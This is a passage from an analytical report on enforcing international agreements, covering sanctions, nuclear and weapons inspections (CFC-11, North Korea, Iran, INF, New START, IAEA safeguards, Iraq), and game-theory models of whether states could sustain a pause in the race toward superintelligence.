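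A serious violation came to light in 2018, when Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012 and were roughly a quarter above their earlier level. Production should have ended worldwide by 2010. Their measurements pointed to eastern Asia but could not identify a country. In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had returned to about their level before the rise.

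The other parties imposed no trade penalty on China. The violators seem to have been companies hiding from their own government, which could use courts and police against them. That fits the managerial account well, although public exposure also gave the government a reason to act. Discovering the violation took about six years, a delay the ozone layer could survive because the damage builds up slowly.

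### North Korea

North Korea is a harder test, because the government itself was breaking the rules and could retaliate. In 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States considered bombing its reactor and began seeking UN sanctions. But North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul. In 1994 the United States and North Korea instead signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors.

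According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions were instrumental in persuading North Korea. The Security Council had not yet imposed any, so if Gallucci was right, the threat of them was enough.

In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions and repeatedly tightened them, with Russian and Chinese support as late as 2017, but North Korea kept its weapons. China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, had reason to fear a collapse on its border and never pressed as hard as it could have.

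Russia then came to want North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and in March 2024 it vetoed further UN monitoring of the sanctions (AP, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The monitors' last report had documented Russia's own violations (Kenyon, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, 2026). A government that votes for a penalty when it has little to lose may be buying from the violator a few years later.

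### Iran and the automatic penalty

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to make the penalty harder to block. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitored the deal, can report a violation, but punishing it is up to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto new sanctions.

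Under the "snapback" provision of the Iran nuclear deal, a member of the deal could complain that Iran was not keeping its commitments, and the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member of the Council could therefore end the relief by vetoing its continuation, but none could use a veto to block the return of sanctions.

The first big penalty, however, fell on Iran while it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount that Iran at first kept its commitments, as IAEA reports confirmed, and reduced its compliance only as American sanctions intensified. If a country is penalized whether or not it complies, the penalty gives it no reason to comply.

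Military force came next. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The United States joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also ended inspections at the bombed sites, because Iran has kept inspectors out since. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. They still don't know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

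France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback that August. On September 19 the Council voted on whether to continue the relief, and the United Nations recorded four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The sanctions returned on September 27. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that Russia and China maintain that snapback never took effect. They had also said they would go on trading with Iran, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*.

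The automatic procedure could formally restore the sanctions, but it could not make unwilling governments apply them. As of September 2026, the committee overseeing the sanctions had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The Council had never approved the members of its expert panel. That month, 11 of the Council's 15 members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension.

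The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) dates the ceasefire to April 8 and a US–Iranian memorandum on ending the war to June 18. In AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), American officials said that under its terms Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two sides had until August 17 to negotiate a final agreement but failed to reach one.

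By late 2026 nobody outside Iran could say where its uranium enriched to 60 percent was. The IAEA had estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, and 60 percent is a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran has not accounted for the stockpile, and that in the latest quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. In November, the IAEA noted regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran keeps enriched uranium.

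So the harshest penalty made some violations harder to commit and all of them harder to detect. It also hurt the United States. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which helped raise American prices, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's defeat in the November elections. President Trump said he would do it again, but Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) judges further escalation unlikely, because both parties would probably resist it. In November Trump said the United States did not need a deal, while in early December Iran's foreign minister said his country would talk if it saw American sincerity.

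Iran says that it refuses to admit inspectors because of the attacks, and that the refusal is not a violation. In September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, with 23 members in favor, three against and eight abstaining, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

### Counting sanctions that worked

North Korea and Iran are famous partly because sanctions did not resolve those disputes, and the broader record is a little better. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, judged sanctions at least partly successful in about 34 percent of 204 cases since the First World War, and in about half of those that sought only a modest change in policy. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition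 of the first book and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in many of the others.

As with price wars in cartels, these figures understate what threats achieve, because when a threat works, sanctions are usually not imposed. Suppose that 100 governments would like to break a treaty and the threat of sanctions stops 80 of them. The other 20 break it, and sanctions bring 5 of them back into compliance. A list of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 25 percent, although the threat and the sanctions together secured compliance from 85 of the 100 governments.

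In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) looked for sanctions threats that governments never had to carry out. He found a significant number, and they won larger concessions than the sanctions that governments did impose. A later dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, includes such threats among its roughly 1,400 cases, but it can't include a government that considered cheating, expected sanctions and dropped the idea before anyone made a threat.

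A success rate is also the wrong number to use in the deterrence condition. Sanctions that fail to change a government's policy may still leave it worse off than if it had complied, and other governments can see that. But lists of sanctions leave out the violations that nobody punished. A would-be cheat has to consider those too, since they show how often the other parties decide to tolerate a violation because punishing it would hurt them more.

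## How much inspection have rival states accepted, and what has it caught?

States can't punish a violation until they detect it, which may require inspecting a rival's factories and military bases. Governments rarely allow such inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons.

Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for arms races, that each side fears the other would cheat, incomplete, because a state could prove that it was complying by letting its rival look everywhere. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

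### The danger of being inspected

Inspectors must therefore have a high enough chance of catching violations to deter cheating. But they must not learn so much that their own government would rather use the information to attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement.

A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose that complying leaves a state 10 better off than the arms race that would follow if its rival caught it cheating. Secretly finishing a new weapon would leave it 50 better off than the race. Each month of cheating has a 10 percent chance of producing the weapon, and if it doesn't, the rival has a chance m of discovering the work. Ignoring the cost of the work and any discounting, a month of cheating is worth

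0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × (1 − m) × 10.

This is more than the 10 from complying unless m is at least 44 percent. If the weapon is harder to build, and a month's work has only a 2 percent chance of success, an m of about 8 percent is enough.

Suppose any inspections good enough to raise m above 30 percent would also show the rival where to strike. The two states can then agree to limit the slow weapon but not the fast one.

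Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only violations, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see the cheating at once and respond as it would have without an agreement. Neither side would be less safe, and both would save the cost of an arms race. This assumes the rival can still respond as quickly, but a country that has closed its own weapons programme to comply may need time to restart it.

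### Limits that needed no inspectors

The naval treaties signed in Washington and London between the world wars limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it. Spies could miss smaller violations, such as Japan's oversized cruiser, but British officials thought these mattered little because Britain would notice a large violation.

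The same governments discussed limits on aircraft and armies but did not agree on any. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as the Allies had shown by supervising defeated Germany. But Britain had let its stocks of war material run dangerously low (the head of its navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard") and relied on other countries not knowing.

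Cold War talks in 1964 on freezing the number of missiles failed. The first SALT agreement succeeded in 1972 because by then both sides had satellites that could count missile silos, so neither had to admit the other's inspectors.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though fear of inspection may not have caused all of it. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics or on American hopes of staying ahead. The best evidence for Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that officials cited fear of inspection in private. In a 1951 report, for example, the CIA weighed the Soviet secrets that inspectors would uncover against the American secrets they would expose.

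Officials can also exaggerate the danger. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

### The missile factory at Votkinsk

That conclusion helped make possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites couldn't reliably monitor this ban, because the missiles were fairly small and travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere." The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in the most sensitive American factories either.

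The treaty instead let each side inspect declared missile sites and keep inspectors permanently outside one factory. The Americans watched the gates of a plant at Votkinsk that made a permitted missile resembling a banned one. A sensor could tell the two apart without revealing how the permitted missile worked. Coe and Vaynman note that American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but thought the arrangement was good enough.

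Official US policy accepted imperfect verification. In 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown called verification of SALT II adequate because the United States would discover any cheating large enough to alter the strategic balance in time to respond. The Reagan administration preferred the stricter-sounding word "effective," but its adviser Paul Nitze described much the same test to the Senate in 1988. The United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit.

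The American standard almost matches the deterrence condition's definition of p, the chance of timely detection, except that it leaves out violations too small to matter. A treaty's supporters and opponents may disagree about which violations those are. Small violations can add up, and in 1992 Secretary of State James Baker said that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

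Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors watched, but inspectors did not expose the best-known problems. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had Soviet missiles of a banned type, which the Soviet Union had not mentioned during the negotiations. After the treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned, American intelligence found that Russia had tested a new cruise missile with a prohibited range. The United States made the accusation public only in 2014. Russia denied it and deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The United States had detected the violation before deployment, but its response did not deprive Russia of the benefit of violating the treaty.

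### Counting warheads, and the end of New START

The treaties on longer-range weapons also gave inspectors a lot of access. Under START I, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors could visit suspicious sites at short notice and constantly monitored certain factories. As Wasil and colleagues explain, New START, which took effect in 2011, dropped the constant monitoring and relied on periodic visits and data exchanges.

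New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, so each side could visit the other's bases with deployed weapons up to ten times a year. On each visit, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. If one side had secretly overloaded a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one, and twenty checks over two years would have had an 88 percent chance.

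The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START. Both sides paused them in 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. The United States made its first formal accusation of a Russian violation in January 2023, over this refusal. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine rather than anything inspectors had found. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits, but without inspections neither could count the other's warheads up close.

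No treaty has replaced New START, which expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), no talks were under way, and Washington had not taken up Moscow's offer to keep the main limits.

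President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. But as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out, China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. On November 19, the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) adds that their statement contained no steps towards limits. It describes one possible opening, which is that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

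### Nuclear safeguards in numbers

States without nuclear weapons have accepted much more inspection than the nuclear powers. The IAEA applied safeguards, its system of accounting and inspection, in 190 states in 2024. It covered only selected facilities in the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

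Safeguards are supposed to deter governments from diverting nuclear material to weapons by making early detection likely. To plan inspections, the IAEA needed to know how much missing material matters and how soon it must be detected. An advisory group proposed numbers in 1977. The agency calls the amount that might be enough for one bomb a "significant quantity," and the time needed to turn material into the metal parts of a bomb its "conversion time." The table gives the values in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. The last column gives the agency's standard goals for detecting a diversion, as quoted in Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005).

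| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The advisory group also recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection, with false alarms in fewer than 5 percent of cases. The agency now sets its targets country by country in internal documents, so an outsider can't simply look up p. Its glossary gives one example of a detection probability, 50 percent for gross defects in a check of fresh reactor fuel, and calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable."

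In 2000, the agency fully met its detection-time goals at only 85 percent of the facilities holding material that could be used in a bomb without further enrichment, according to FDD (2017), an American think tank.

Cochran objects that the one-month goal is too slow even when the agency meets it. He estimates that Los Alamos took nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. A government that knew the date of a monthly inspection could remove metal the day after it and finish the parts weeks before inspectors returned. If the inspectors came on a random day each month, they would have about a one-in-three chance of arriving during any given ten-day period. Even then, Cochran thinks there would be too little time for the agency to report to the Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work.

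The conversion times are deliberately cautious. They leave out the time to assemble the bomb, and they assume that the government has already built and tested everything else it needs, as a government planning to cheat presumably would have.

Measurement error can also hide missing plutonium. A small reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, might handle 80 tonnes of fuel a year containing about 800 kilograms of plutonium. If the plant's accounts are typically off by 0.5 to 1 percent, between 4 and 8 kilograms could go missing each year without looking unusual. Cochran estimates that in a plant ten times larger, a government could divert enough for a bomb in about a month. The accounts alone might not reveal the diversion, though cameras and seals make it harder.

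### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq also had a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that parts of the programme had been close to the research sites the agency was inspecting.

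The inspectors had mostly done what governments asked, which was to verify declared material. Iraq cheated where they did not inspect, so the high chance of detection at declared sites did not deter it. American intelligence also failed to discover how far the programme had got.

The IAEA then began to check whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. Under an additional agreement introduced in 1997, inspectors can visit other locations with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for buildings on a site they are already inspecting. The host can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial or security secrets, provided the inspectors can still do their job. Inspectors also take dust samples, because particles escaping from equipment can show what a plant has been making. Inspectors had already caught North Korea under-reporting its plutonium in 1992, but an Iranian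 opposition group, rather than the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

After the Gulf War, Iraq had to accept some of the most intrusive inspections in history. Even so, Coe and Vaynman report that most of its biological weapons programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Inspectors were already suspicious because foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals needed.

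Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons and also protected his life.

Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he and his officials worried about this danger. Most American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. But inspectors could not confirm that Iraq had no weapons without exposing Saddam to people who wanted to kill him.

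### The Soviet germ programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected that the anthrax had come from the laboratory but could not prove it.

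Western governments learned the scale of the programme, one of the largest violations in the history of arms control, from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected in 1989. The violation had gone on for more than fifteen years when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

Wasil and colleagues take the Soviet case as evidence that agreements need verification. But inspections might not have been enough, since Iraq hid a lot from inspectors with far more power than most treaties would grant. A plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before inspectors arrive. Inspections could still have forced the Soviet Union to work on a smaller scale or take more risks. When other countries proposed inspections in 2001, the United States refused, partly to protect its companies' secrets.

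The Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further. It lets any member demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

### What makes a violation easy to find

Detection has worked best for large objects that inspectors or satellites can count, such as battleships and missile silos. These also take a long time to build, so a government that spots an extra one has time to respond. Aircraft factories were harder to monitor in the 1930s because they could quickly switch from civilian to military production.

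Nuclear weapons are small enough to hide. The plants that make the material for them used to be huge, but a centrifuge plant can be much smaller. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would cover about 500 square metres, roughly two tennis courts, and use less than 100 kilowatts of power. Inspectors can monitor such a plant closely if they know where it is, but they may struggle to find a secret one.

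The stage of production that a ban covers also matters. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making bomb material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Inspectors could check the first at a fairly small number of large plants that work slowly. To check the second, they might have to search many military bases for work that is quick, small and easy to pass off as testing ordinary explosives. The first ban is easier to monitor and exposes fewer military secrets.

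A neutral inspectorate can reduce the danger further by telling the other side only whether a country is complying. But both sides have to trust the inspectorate, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gave other governments a reason not to. Countries with a free press and privately owned factories have less to lose from inspections, since outsiders already know a lot about them.

The number of weapons an agreement allows also affects how good detection has to be. If two rivals may each keep a hundred nuclear weapons, one that hides a few more gains little, so it matters little if inspectors miss them. But the same few could be decisive if both rivals have given up all their weapons.

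## What if a single successful violation could win everything?

Some people expect that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would gain an even bigger advantage than a few hidden nuclear weapons would give it in a disarmed world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. If they are right, an uncaught violation of an AI agreement might be worth far more than the 3.2 in the running example.

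Suppose a successful violation is worth 100. Compliance is still worth 2.5, and the race is still worth 1.0 because it offers an even chance of winning or losing everything. The gain from cheating, g, is now 97.5. If a caught cheat ends up back in the race, it loses 99, so the chance of timely detection must be at least 97.5/99, or more than 98 percent. A further penalty of 100 raises the loss to 199 and lowers the required chance to 49 percent.

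| Value of uncaught cheating (T) | Detection needed if a caught cheat returns to the race | Detection needed with a further penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 83% | 7% |
| 100 | 98.5% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 91% |

A penalty of 100 is 40 times what a party gets from the pause, and it is hard to think of one that large short of war.

A penalty may also be impossible to impose. A country that had won everything could ignore an embargo or disarm whoever tried to enforce it. Detection is therefore useful only if it comes before the win. But until then, the other parties' threat to respond is unusually credible, because few governments would tolerate a violation that was about to put them at a rival's mercy.

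### How decisive would the prize be?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would let a country dominate its rivals. AI improves in steps, and a lead of one step may not be enough. The country might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because spies can steal a trained model and a frightened rival can attack data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

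On the other hand, AI that does AI research might very quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage.

A government can be tempted to cheat even if it isn't convinced that the prize is decisive. If it thinks that uncaught cheating has a 10 percent chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields 3.2, then T is about 12.9. If the race is the only penalty, deterrence requires an 87 percent chance of detection.

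### The RAND model

The payoffs so far have left out the danger of the technology itself. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes this danger in a simple model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. One of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives a payoff of B from using the technology once it exists.

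If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, H, for the added risk of catastrophe. (The RAND study writes this cost as c, which is easy to confuse with the payoff C.)

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its gain from doing so is

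T − C = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − H.

So accelerating is better whatever the rival does if **(0.5 − x)(A − B) > H**. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows a country's payoffs with a small and a large risk cost.

| | H = 10 | H = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone (T) | 66 | 46 |
| Both hold back (C) | 60 | 60 |
| Both accelerate (D) | 50 | 30 |
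| It holds back alone (S) | 34 | 14 |

When H is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. A country gains 6 by cheating but loses 16 if it is caught in time and ends up in the race, so the chance of detection must be at least 37.5 percent to deter cheating.

When H is 30, a country that trusts its rival to hold back would lose 14 by accelerating, so it holds back even without the threat of a penalty. But racing is also stable, because once the rival accelerates, the country bears the risk whatever it does, and accelerating too improves its odds of being first and gets it 30 instead of 14. This is a coordination game, in which each side wants to do what the other does. Holding back is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will also hold back is at least 16/H, which is 53 percent when H is 30 and 16 percent when H is 100.

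Racing stays stable at any level of danger only because the model assumes that a second racer adds no risk, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it might. If the added risk lowered a country's payoff by more than 16, the country would rather come second than join the race.

### When arrival ends the game

In reality, countries can change pace as they go. In the repeated version of the RAND model, AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability z, which ends the game. Until then, the countries can follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which they hold back until one accelerates and then race permanently.

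In the prisoner's dilemma with H = 10, ignoring for now what the countries earn while they wait, each can expect 60 if both always hold back. A country that accelerates gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round. If it doesn't arrive, the rival notices and both race, which is worth 50. When z is 10 percent, accelerating is worth 0.1 × 66 + 0.9 × 50 = 51.6 on average, so the country holds back. It would accelerate only if z were above 62.5 percent.

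The deterrence condition again requires that the chance of the rival being able to respond before the contest ends, 1 − z, be at least 37.5 percent. Slow detection makes z larger because a round lasts as long as the rival takes to notice and respond.

Abraham and colleagues keep z constant but note that it could rise as knowledge accumulates. If both sides know in which round z will pass 62.5 percent, they will expect a race in that round whatever they do now, and cooperation will unravel backwards from there, just as it does from a known last period. An agreement is therefore at greatest risk when the technology seems close, though uncertainty about the date helps to sustain it.

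The countries also earn income from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. If each earns 2 more per round when both hold back than when both race, then with z at 10 percent, holding back earns each an extra 18 on average. But if faster development earns more in the meantime, as it may for companies that sell access to the newest models, this income favors racing instead.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

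*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as starting in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only once Root adds accumulating risks, such as misuse and loss of control.

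Other writers think those risks belong in the payoffs from the start. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side does best to comply if the other complies and to defect if the other defects. In the paper's illustration, C is 10, T is 2, D is 1 and S is 0. A country with these payoffs should comply if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The paper concludes that a treaty could work with verification that is far from perfect, and would probably need little enforcement.

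Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma after adding the benefits of cooperating on safety to the payoff for mutual restraint. But they are more cautious about what it would take to sustain an agreement. They think enforcement would need to be "very strong", and they know of few concrete proposals for it.

Even a small chance of losing control of superintelligence can remove the temptation to cheat, if losing control would be much worse than winning would be good. Suppose that a country that breaks the pause either wins or loses control of its AI, and that losing control is m times as bad as winning is good, both compared with the pause. Cheating breaks even when the chance of losing control is 1/(1 + m). That chance is 50 percent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

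The harm from losing the race to a rival does not appear in that calculation. However great that harm, it is a reason to race only if the rival might race too. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, with results it considers just as bad, so it builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, without any penalty.

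In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two competing AI firms and find conditions under which each view holds. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, and the firms hold back when it is high. At levels in between, either behavior can last. In one example, restraint becomes possible at half the level of danger that rules out racing. When firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint in this middle range survives only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a cheater build up a large lead. In their related paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), high danger makes each firm want to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition,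 in which each holds out in the hope that the other will quit.

### Doubting the danger, or accepting it

These arguments for restraint work only on a government that takes the danger seriously. Suppose that winning is better than the pause by 97.5, that losing control is worse than the pause by nine times that amount, and that the true chance of losing control is 10 percent. Cheating then gains nothing on average. But a government that puts the chance at 2 percent expects to gain 78 by cheating, so it will need to be deterred.

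A government may also believe the danger is real and race anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare the AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." Officials who consider defeat unacceptable might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

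Even careful governments can disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. If each of five governments has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its project is safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will.

The trust dilemma is probably a good description of two governments that both fear losing control. But leaders and their opinions change, and a treaty that relied on shared fear would fail as soon as one party stopped being afraid. Inspections and penalties strong enough for a prisoner's dilemma would also reassure the parties in a trust dilemma, although they would make joining more burdensome.

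### Small steps

When the parties can't count on punishing cheating later, they can limit how much a cheat gains at once. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two donors who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. Whoever pays first might be cheated. If they divide the donations into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith without risking more than one payment.

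Two countries that had agreed to shut down AI chips could likewise do so 5 percent at a time, with inspections in between. If one country cheated at a step, the other would fall behind by only 5 percent before it found out and stopped, so the cheater would gain little and lose the rest of the agreement.

The agreement is weakest at the last step, because a party that cheats then has no further steps to lose. The agreement must therefore keep benefiting the parties after they have completed it.

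Dividing the agreement into small steps also depends on a small violation bringing only a small gain. If a country must get 15 levels ahead to dominate its rival, it has to keep cheating through many rounds of inspection. But if one secret training run could start a rapid, self-sustaining improvement in AI, small steps would help much less.

### Bonds and hostages

The parties can also hand over something valuable in advance, which they forfeit if they cheat. A bond held by a neutral country makes the penalty more credible, because the holder only has to keep what it already has, and nobody needs to organise an embargo or give up trade.

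With T at 100, a caught cheat loses 99 by returning to the race and also forfeits the bond. The bond must be worth about 23 if inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding a violation in time, and 96 if they have a 50 percent chance.

A party that complies could lose that bond through a false alarm. Mutual compliance is worth only 1.5 more than the race, while a party would lose 97.5 from a false alarm, counting the bond and the end of the pause. If the chance of a false alarm is above about 1.5 percent, the party is better off staying out. With the smaller bond, it could accept a chance of up to about 6 percent. A bond therefore can't easily make up for bad inspections, because the worse the inspections are, the riskier it is to post one.

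Rulers used to guarantee treaties by giving each other hostages, often their own children. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business contracts in *Credible Commitments* (1983) and pointed out that whoever holds a valuable hostage may look for an excuse to keep it. He suggested that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one, because the best hostage matters a great deal to the giver but is worth little to the holder.

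Money fails that test, and so do AI chips if the holder can use them. A country could instead put many of its chips in a neutral country whose operators could switch them off but not run them. This would raise the loss from cheating and also lower the gain, because the first country would have fewer chips for a secret project.

Even so, Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's concern for its survival. A state that won everything by cheating might also be able to take back its bond. Bonds and hostages work better against ordinary temptations than against a prize of 100.

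### Sharing the benefits

If the loser of a race would do nearly as well as the winner, nobody has much reason to cheat. In the RAND example with H = 10, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20. Suppose the countries agree to share the benefits so that the winner gets 80 and the loser 40, which leaves the total unchanged. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.2 × 40 = 8 instead of 16. This is less than the 10 it loses from the added risk, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

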